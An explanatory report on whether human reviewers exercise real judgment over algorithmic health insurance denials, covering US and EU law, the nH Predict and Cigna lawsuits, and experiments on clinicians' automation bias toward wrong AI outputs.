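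The Texas ban on an automated system "partly" making a denial looks better suited to this case, but it has a similar weakness. Software that recommends a denial falls within the law's definition of an automated decision system, and the patient's lawyer would argue that it partly made the decision. The insurer would answer that legislators considered but did not enact a ban on suggesting and assisting. If the summary contained no recommendation, the insurer could call it administrative support.

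A ban on AI as the "sole" basis is also very easy to satisfy. If the physician opens the patient's chart for thirty seconds before signing, the software is no longer the only source, but the physician is only slightly more likely to find the note about choking. A duty to consider specific material protects the patient better, although a regulator can enforce it only by finding out what the reviewer opened. Colorado's requirement that AI systems keep audit logs could help.

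None of the eight laws plainly requires a clinician to approve the use of a forecast to choose when to review a patient's stay, a step that is not itself a denial. UnitedHealth acknowledges using nH Predict for this purpose. Colorado's law comes closest to addressing this use, because insurers there will have to tell regulators at which points in the process they use AI.

### Federal rules, and the patients whom state laws miss

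The Medicare Act overrides state law for most of what Medicare Advantage plans do, so the judge in the nH Predict lawsuit dismissed all the claims except those based on contract. When a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical necessity, the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations* requires a physician or another appropriate health professional to review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license, sufficient medical expertise, and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. naviHealth lets only physicians deny coverage, which is stricter than the rule requires.

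CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (February 2024) allows Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but requires each decision to be based on the individual patient's circumstances. AAMC's *CMS addresses use AI Medicare Advantage plans* quotes the memo's position that an algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from a larger dataset instead of the patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. Under the memo, a plan may use an algorithm to help predict length of stay, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care.

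This guidance fits the Walter case closely, though it came almost five years after her denial. It would forbid a medical director to end coverage on day 17 because the forecast had been 16.6 days, but it would still allow a review that day. A plan that reviews early and often has more opportunities to deny coverage. In 2024, CMS also proposed rules on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize them.

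Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, relies mostly on private managed care plans. eCFR's *§ 438.210 Coverage and authorization of services* sets the terms of their contracts with the states. According to KFF, the federal regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. That wording seems to rule out denials by software alone, but the regulations do not directly address automation. States can add requirements through their contracts. California's law applies to its Medicaid plans only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs and does not put federal funding at risk. Washington's legislators said they intended to extend their protections to Medicaid plans "as soon as feasible", but for now the protections cover people with commercial insurance and not those on Medicaid.

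The largest gap concerns employer coverage. Instead of buying insurance, many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer or another administrator to process them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law, and KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in one. The same insurer could therefore use the same software to assess requests from two workers in California, while the state's rule on AI protected only the one whose employer had bought a policy.

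ERISA requires a "full and fair review" of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when an administrator uses AI. In the one relevant case it has brought, the department accused a large administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without individually assessing medical necessity. The settlement created a fund for the affected patients. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the case suggests that the department regards a denial with no human review as a breach. It does not address whether a physician who signs a denial based on a summary meets the requirement, since that involves some human review.

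To reassure patients in all these markets, many insurers made a voluntary pledge in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues.

The state laws may not last, because the Trump administration wants Congress to pass national AI standards that would override those it considers "cumbersome". KFF describes several steps toward this goal. Republicans in Congress tried but failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. An AI Action Plan in July 2025 recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with burdensome rules, and an executive order in December created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the administration's later framework recommends that states keep their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud.

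As of KFF's review in May 2026, these were recommendations and threats of litigation, and none had displaced a state utilization-review law. Arizona's law would be hard to challenge as a law about AI, because it regulates medical directors and does not mention AI. California's and Colorado's provisions on what information the software may use are more vulnerable to that challenge.

### A pilot in traditional Medicare

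Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has historically required little prior authorization. CMS is testing more of it through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) Model, a pilot that began in January 2026. CMS contracts with AI companies to review requests in six states for certain services that it considers prone to overuse.

When CMS announced the WISeR model, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request, as in Medicare Advantage. The payment arrangement is more unusual because each company earns a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. A medical director at naviHealth works for a company that benefits in a general way from lower spending, whereas a WISeR vendor's revenue is tied directly to the requests it refuses. The vendor also supplies the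 clinicians who must approve each refusal.

This could work well if the selected services really are wasteful and the quality adjustment is large enough to penalize careless denials. But CMS cannot judge whether it has worked from savings, because spending will fall whether the vendors refuse useless procedures or useful ones. CMS would also need to follow the patients whose requests the vendors refused, compare them with similar patients elsewhere, and count the doctors who stopped submitting requests.

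### The arguments over automation

Insurers argue for automation partly because they process millions of claims a year and state law gives them little time for each request. Washington allows three calendar days for standard electronic requests and one for urgent ones. Utah's new law allows seven days, or 72 hours for urgent care. If software clears simple requests at once, patients get answers sooner and clinicians can spend their time on doubtful cases.

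The companies also defend the reviews themselves. UnitedHealth notes in its filing that Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly to contain costs through private plans, and that CMS has called utilization management an important means of reducing inappropriate care. The company presents nH Predict as a planning aid. A family that knows roughly when a patient will come home has time to arrange home care or install safety devices. It is also reasonable to argue that software makes reviews more consistent, since it will treat identical records alike, while two physicians may read the same chart differently.

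Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law on prior authorization, argues that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). But the law also lets other licensed professionals deny requests within their scope of practice. And an insurer's medical director has normally taken the same oath as the doctor whose request he or she refuses, so the oath cannot be what protects the patient.

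Straight Arrow News' *Arizona bill restricting AI in medical decisions advances to Senate* reports a more practical objection from the Arizona Medical Association, that patients with the same condition differ in ways data points do not always capture. This is a good reason to have a person read the record, particularly for a test like Medicare's, which depends on what the individual patient can manage at home. It is a weaker reason to prefer a physician's decision to a program's if the physician rushes through the record and the program analyzes it thoroughly.

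Biased data can also distort an insurer's predictions. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used past health spending as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often had less spent on them because they had less access to care. A medical director who reviews one file at a time would be unlikely to notice this bias, because each prediction could look plausible on its own.

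Few insurers now openly defend denying coverage on medical grounds without involving a clinician, and few critics object to software approving coverage. The two sides disagree about which cases the software sends to a physician, when it sends them, and how much of the record the physician reads before signing.

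## What makes a reviewer's judgment independent

An insurer's physician can deny a claim after studying the patient's chart for half an hour, or by clicking once on a list that software has prepared. The file may show the same signature either way. The second premise of the argument for human review is that the reviewer judges the case, and testing it requires some way to tell whether the reviewer did so or only signed.

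One test of independence is whether the reviewer's conclusion depends on the patient as well as the software's output. Suppose the software produces the same output for two stroke patients, but the nurses' notes record that one of them chokes on his food. A reviewer who judges independently could reach different conclusions about the two, while one who only signs will treat them alike. A physician who reads the record and finds that the forecast was right has still judged the case, so independence in this sense does not require a reviewer to ignore the software or disagree with it often.

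### Five conditions

A reviewer can judge independently only if five conditions hold:

1. The reviewer has the patient's record and not only the software's output.
2. The reviewer has expertise relevant to the question.
3. The reviewer has enough time for the case.
4. The reviewer may disagree with the output.
5. The reviewer's employer does not penalize disagreement.

Without the patient's record, a reviewer cannot distinguish between two patients with the same model output. A summary helps only if it includes the facts that matter, and the reviewer cannot tell from the summary what it leaves out. Insurers can object that reading every record in full would be expensive and would usually change nothing. That is a good reason to let reviewers decide how much to read, but they need access to the whole record to make that decision.

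A reviewer needs enough clinical expertise to recognize which facts in the record matter. Stroke patients who cannot swallow safely may inhale food and develop pneumonia, so a physician who treats such patients will notice a note about choking that another physician might overlook. The reviewer also needs to know the tool's limits. UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict uses data only from stays in skilled nursing facilities and is not designed for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. A reviewer who did not know this might trust its forecast for a patient who belongs in a rehabilitation hospital.

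The time a review needs varies by case, so no fixed number of minutes suits all of them. A duplicate bill may take seconds, and 200 pages about a stroke may take half an hour. The reviewer needs to be able to spend longer on a hard case without falling behind a quota.

A reviewer's right to disagree with a model depends partly on formal authority, which can be limited to one direction. For example, naviHealth's care coordinators may approve more days of coverage than the model forecasts, but they may not end coverage sooner.

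The fifth condition is separate from the fourth because an employer can allow disagreement on paper and still penalize it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that the insurer Cigna tracks every minute its staff doctors spend deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a medical director who had worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching mistakes in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared, including the wrong name, the wrong body part and the wrong disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said that doctors met their productivity targets by denying requests.

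This is one former employee's account, and nurses, not software, made the mistakes. But it shows how a speed quota can indirectly penalize disagreement, because accepting what a file says takes less time than finding out that it is wrong.

Employers need some way to correct reviewers who override the software without good reason. A physician who overrides every output may be careless or stubborn. An employer can judge that physician against a second physician's readings of a sample of the same records. Judging reviewers instead by how far they depart from the software's output penalizes them most when the software is most wrong.

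### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for almost a year of further care, until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit over nH Predict filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who lost coverage because, they allege, the tool took the place of a physician.

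Besides the length of stay, nH Predict estimates how much function the patient will regain, how intensive the therapy will be, and how likely a return to the hospital is. It also reports where similar patients went when they left. Its length-of-stay forecast describes how long similar past patients stayed, which may not be how long this patient needs to stay. Some of those patients may have gone home because an insurer stopped paying. Even a well-made forecast does not show how widely stays vary. If it is the median stay, half of similar patients will stay longer.

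naviHealth reportedly expected its staff to keep close to these forecasts. Internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. For a forecast of 16.6 days, like the one for Frances Walter, 1% is about four hours. No one could meet that for each patient, so the target makes sense only as an average. But an average can also create pressure. A coordinator with 20 such patients would have 332 forecast days and a margin of about three. One patient who needed five extra days would use up more than the whole margin unless others left early.

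If the report is accurate, the target violated the fifth condition for anyone it covered. UnitedHealth replies, as it does throughout the case, that the tool helps people plan and that physicians decide on denials without relying on it. If that is true, it answers the charge for the physicians, but it is a weaker answer for the coordinators, who choose the review dates and decide which patients to refer to a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the forecast could refer more patients, and sooner, without denying anyone.

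The plaintiffs get some support from a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after hospital stays, which the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the summary of the report in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The rise could be due to the tool's forecasts, to stricter reviewers or to both, because naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month that its tool came into use for these plans.

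The best-known number in the case is an alleged "90% error rate" for nH Predict, which is based on appealed denials. The complaint alleges that about 90% of these denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the overall error rate lower than 90%. But many people with equally strong cases may have been too ill to appeal, and federal inspectors have also found high reversal rates for appealed denials of nursing facility stays.

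A reversed denial shows that someone later disagreed with the decision to stop paying, perhaps after seeing new records, but it does not show that the forecast was wrong. If physicians made every decision without relying on the tool, as UnitedHealth argues in its defense, then the reversals count against the physicians.

#### What the court will decide, and what UnitedHealth must disclose

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that the Medicare Act overrode all but two of the plaintiffs' claims, both for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court can check whether the company kept this promise without deciding whether any patient qualified for more care under Medicare's rules. In June 2025, the judge confirmed that the plaintiffs may claim only for breaches of those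 documents.

The case therefore depends on whether the reviewer made a judgment or only signed the decision. The accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts does not settle it for either side.

On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over much of the evidence that bears on this question. UnitedHealth had 21 days to produce:

- its policies and training for reviewing nursing facility stays since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict;
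- documents on how the tool works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, along with the developers' names;
- documents on the purchase of naviHealth that concern claims for care after a hospital stay or the savings the company expected on them;
- records of government investigations into its use of nH Predict or other AI in such claims;
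- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017;
- documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of the board's members;
- the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

The pay and discipline records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. The names would let the plaintiffs question the reviewers about what they read and how long they took.

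The judge did not require the company to produce information about its overall profits or the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, Chipman and Graham (2026), two lawyers at a firm that advises insurers, see this as protection for proprietary information. The judge's stated reason was narrower. She was not persuaded that the material was relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs can therefore investigate how people used the forecasts but will find it hard to test how accurate the forecasts were.

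The latest available docket entry (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) records a hearing on September 1, 2026, at which Judge Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. The court has not decided whether the case can proceed as a class action or whether nH Predict made any coverage decision.

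### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The Cigna dispute is mostly about the first and third conditions, the record and the time. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy does not cover that procedure for that diagnosis, the system sends the claim to a medical director along with similar claims. PxDx applies fixed criteria rather than forecasting anything, but it raises the same question of whether the person who signs is exercising independent judgment.

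Plaintiffs in a California class action say that Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs took these figures from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. A person reading at a normal speed gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor says in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023).

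In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not offer another. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that the review comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim.

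Cigna reasonably argues that some claims need very little judgment, but this is true only if the diagnosis code on the bill is right and complete. If a policy covers a test for five diagnoses and the bill lists a sixth, the chart may add nothing, and a doctor who has seen many such bills may recognize the next one almost at once. A doctor who sees only the code, however, cannot discover that a clerk entered the wrong one, or that the patient also has one of the five covered diagnoses. Patients can appeal and send more information, but this does not help the many who never appeal.

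Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, even assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard of review. He wrote that the company was in effect letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

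This is the clearest judicial statement so far that signing a decision is not the same as exercising judgment. However, the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. He interpreted the promise but made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not handled their claims.

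The remaining plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Both sides had proposed in an August *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027, and that the plaintiffs reply by March 15.

Both lawsuits have survived largely because the insurers promised a human decision in their plan documents. Chipman and Graham advise insurers to match their practice to such promises. An insurer could do this by giving its physicians more time, but it could also promise less. If it promised less, contract law would offer patients little protection, and they would depend on the statutes and Medicare rules that require a qualified reviewer regardless of the plan's terms.

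### Denials with no individual review

In July 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that handles claims for self-funded employer plans, over two practices. The department accused UMR of denying claims in bulk.

The first concerned emergency care. Under federal law, an insurer must judge an emergency claim by whether a "prudent layperson" with the patient's symptoms would have sought emergency care. Someone with crushing chest pain meets this test even if the cause turns out to be heartburn. According to Healthcare Dive, UMR allegedly used two lists of diagnosis codes and denied claims with any other diagnosis without further review. A diagnosis code records what the doctors found, not what the patient felt beforehand, so even a skilled reviewer with ample time could not have applied the legal test from the code alone.

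The second practice was UMR's handling of urine drug screens, for which it "applied no standard and simply denied all claims", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023). From August 2018, UMR paid for some screens done in an emergency. In October 2019, it stopped citing lack of medical necessity for its denials and began asking providers for more records instead. That change would have made the denials look more like individual decisions, but the department still regarded them as violations.

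UnitedHealth told The Messenger that the case dealt with "administrative processes that are no longer in place" (*Labor Department Sues UnitedHealth Group Unit for Rejecting ER Claims, Affecting Thousands*). UMR agreed to pay $20.25 million, and the acting labor secretary asked the court to approve the settlement, according to Mondaq's *UnitedHealth TPA Settles DOL Suit Based on Improper ER Claim Review Processes*. The allegations covered more than 2,100 employer plans. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on how much individual review the law requires.

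The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states including Ohio and Michigan, has since decided that an administrator who denies coverage for lack of medical necessity must explicitly acknowledge and refute the treating physician's recommendation and refer to the relevant medical criteria. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Implies New Requirements for Denial of Coverage Communications* (2026) notes that federal regulations do not require this and that a higher court might reconsider it. A reviewer who had seen only a code would struggle to write such a refutation. But software can now draft a persuasive one in seconds, so a well-argued letter is weaker evidence of human judgment than it used to be.

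### When software chooses which cases the physician sees

A physician could meet all five conditions in every case and still be less independent than they appear. Many insurers use software to approve straightforward requests and send the rest to a clinician, so they can truthfully say that AI never denies care. Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

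Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that this is technically true but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". The physician no longer reviews a random sample of requests, only those the software has declined to approve. Sutter's employer has an interest in getting claims paid, and she does not accuse physicians of bias, but the process she describes raises a real difficulty.

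A physician who sees only doubtful requests may come to expect that most requests are doubtful, and then treat a case's arrival as a reason to deny it before opening the record. This is partly sensible, because a good filter sends the weaker requests. But software may also hold back a request because a doctor's office left a field blank, which is no evidence of whether the patient needs care.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 800 and sends 200 to physicians, who deny 100 of them. The insurer then tightens the software's settings so that 300 requests go to physicians. The old settings would have approved the extra 100, so physicians who judge each case on its record should deny very few of them, perhaps five. But if the physicians have become used to denying half the requests they receive, they will deny 150 in total instead of 105. The change in settings would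 have caused the increase, even though a physician signed every denial.

An insurer could tell which of these was happening by comparing denial rates before and after such a change. It could also approve a random sample of easy requests as usual, then add unmarked copies to the physicians' queue. If physicians wanted to deny many of the copies, either the software was approving too much or the physicians were too ready to refuse. No patient would have to wait for the result. More simply, Sutter asks insurers to publish their rates of approval, denial and reversal separately for requests that the software routed to clinicians and those it did not.

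The case for routing is strong despite this difficulty. Sutter's own company is working with a national insurer on radiology requests that no person handles on either side. Answers come back within an hour, and she reports a 92% success rate. Without routing, physicians would also have less time for each doubtful case, which would weaken the third condition.

The same question arises in WISeR, the prior authorization pilot in traditional Medicare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot's denial rates are inappropriately high. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the group sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the program's design, safeguards and performance. A high denial rate could mean the services are as wasteful as CMS believed. Records of what the software sent to clinicians, and what the clinicians then did, would help answer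 the question.

### When the score itself counts as the decision

American law focuses mostly on who made the final decision, while European law also considers whether that decision was a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. All three exceptions require safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the result.

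Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee give each output token approval. The guidance calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These requirements correspond to the first, second and fourth conditions above.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it refused to disclose the weights, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, since the bank had decided whether to lend.

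The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was low. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could decline to explain a score it had merely supplied and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

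The ruling concerned credit, but it could matter a great deal for clinical scores. The closest parallel would be a European insurer that bought forecasts of length of stay from another company and nearly always stopped paying on the predicted date. The forecast might then count as the decision, even if a physician signed every denial letter. If so, the patient could demand an explanation from the company that produced the forecast.

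Article 22 allows automated decisions based on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals usually process health data on a different legal ground, the provision of care, which does not meet this requirement. A hospital whose staff followed a score automatically might therefore need such a law or the consent of patients who may be too ill to give it.

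A deterioration score on a ward is further from the SCHUFA case. At Stanford, the alert prompts a nurse and a physician to discuss the patient, and what they do next seems to be their own decision. A hospital that runs the tool itself can also answer the patient's questions, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. The ruling's implications are less clear for patients whose scores stay below the threshold. Nobody reviews those scores, but the patients still receive ordinary care, and a court might well conclude that the software has not decided anything about them.

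Much would depend on how a court established that staff "draw strongly" on a score, because the most obvious evidence, how often they follow it, can mislead. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. A physician who judges every case perfectly will agree with it in 95 cases, and one who signs without looking will agree in all 100. A court that saw only the agreement rates might wrongly conclude that the careful physician's review was a formality. The two physicians differ only in the five cases where the tool is wrong, so those are the cases in which to look for independent judgment.

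## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

The third premise of the argument for human review is that people who judge a case notice when the output is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians wrong outputs and counting how many they correct. They also need to count the correct outputs that clinicians overrule, since a reviewer who fixes some errors but introduces others may leave patients no better off.

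### When a check improves on the tool

Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct outputs. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review helps only when (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *a* × *s*, which means that the reviewer corrects more outputs than he or she spoils.

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs lowers accuracy to 88.5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly changes 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls even though the reviewer is six times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, because the tool produces nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

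Equivalently, review helps only if the tool's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is about 86% for this reviewer. As tools improve, a reviewer therefore has to become more selective to avoid doing harm.

The same reviewer would do much better with alerts, because most alerts are wrong. In the earlier example, only 400 of the hospital's 1,350 alerts were correct. The reviewer would dismiss 285 of the false alarms and 20 of the true ones, raising the share of correct decisions from 30% to 49%. But the formula counts all mistakes equally, and dismissing a true alert could leave a patient with sepsis untreated. If the hospital considers a missed patient more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, even this review does more harm than good.

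A reviewer cannot reach a high *c* and a low *s* just by disagreeing often. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) includes a model in which a clinician follows the tool equally often whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. The model implies that overriding the tool raises accuracy only if the clinician is more accurate than the tool. A less accurate clinician can still help, but only by overriding the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The third premise is that clinicians can do this.

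### Two experiments from 2023

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats such simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence of harm.

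In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomized trial using vignettes (short patient descriptions). Clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations of the predictions did not reliably prevent this.

### Wrong risk scores

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues next ran an experiment with numerical scores much like those of a hospital's prediction tool, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states, most of them physicians, and gave each nine cases based on real patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive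 pulmonary disease. They had no help with the first three cases, but for the other six a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, with a score above 50 meaning the patient probably had it. In three of those six, the researchers had flagged at least one score as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

Clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time when they saw the flagged scores, compared with 62% on the same kind of decision without the model. The scores led them to give more unnecessary treatment and to withhold more needed treatment.

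The clinicians would have made many of these mistakes without any AI, because the decisions that the model got wrong were also hard for people. They got 62% of those decisions right without the model's influence and 50% with it. A hospital that expects reviewers to catch a tool's errors is assuming that the tool fails on cases that people find easier.

In one experiment, the tool failed on such cases and participants still followed it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess 10 historical intensive care cases. Each participant worked under different conditions: without AI help, with a percentage likelihood that the patient would soon need emergency care, with chart notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. Participants rated their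 concern about each patient on a scale up to 10, and the researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes in how much more concerned participants were about the emergencies than about the other patients, not in the share of correct answers. A fall of 100% would mean that they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies. Yet nurses without AI had easily handled the cases on which the algorithm struggled.

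In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them. The residents recommended the right next step in 84% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 67% of cases with a wrong one. Almost all of the fall came from residents in their first three years, whose accuracy on malignant cases dropped from 92% to 48%.

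The junior residents had some doubts about the bad AI estimates. Their median confidence was 4 out of 5 in good estimates and 3 in bad ones. They still often made the wrong recommendation, so part of the problem may be that people notice an error but do not trust themselves enough to act on it.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives a clinician a diagnosis and an argument for it, which offers more to check than a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of such advice that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult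 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

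The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Experience

In most of the imaging experiments, experienced readers were less likely than less experienced ones to follow wrong outputs. Here, *c* is the share of cases in which a reader is right although the output is wrong, and *s* is the share in which a reader is wrong although the output is right. The values of *c* and *s* from two experiments give a rough idea of how accurate a tool would have to be for review by these readers to make decisions worse.

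| Readers | Right when the output was right | Right when the output was wrong | Tool accuracy above which their review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 67% |
| Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 91% |

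If a tool were right 90% of the time, the advanced residents would raise its accuracy to 90.6%, and the early-stage residents would lower it to 74%. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from small experiments and an estimate of cancer risk does not correspond exactly to a recommendation for a biopsy.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar difference by experience among nine readers of 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

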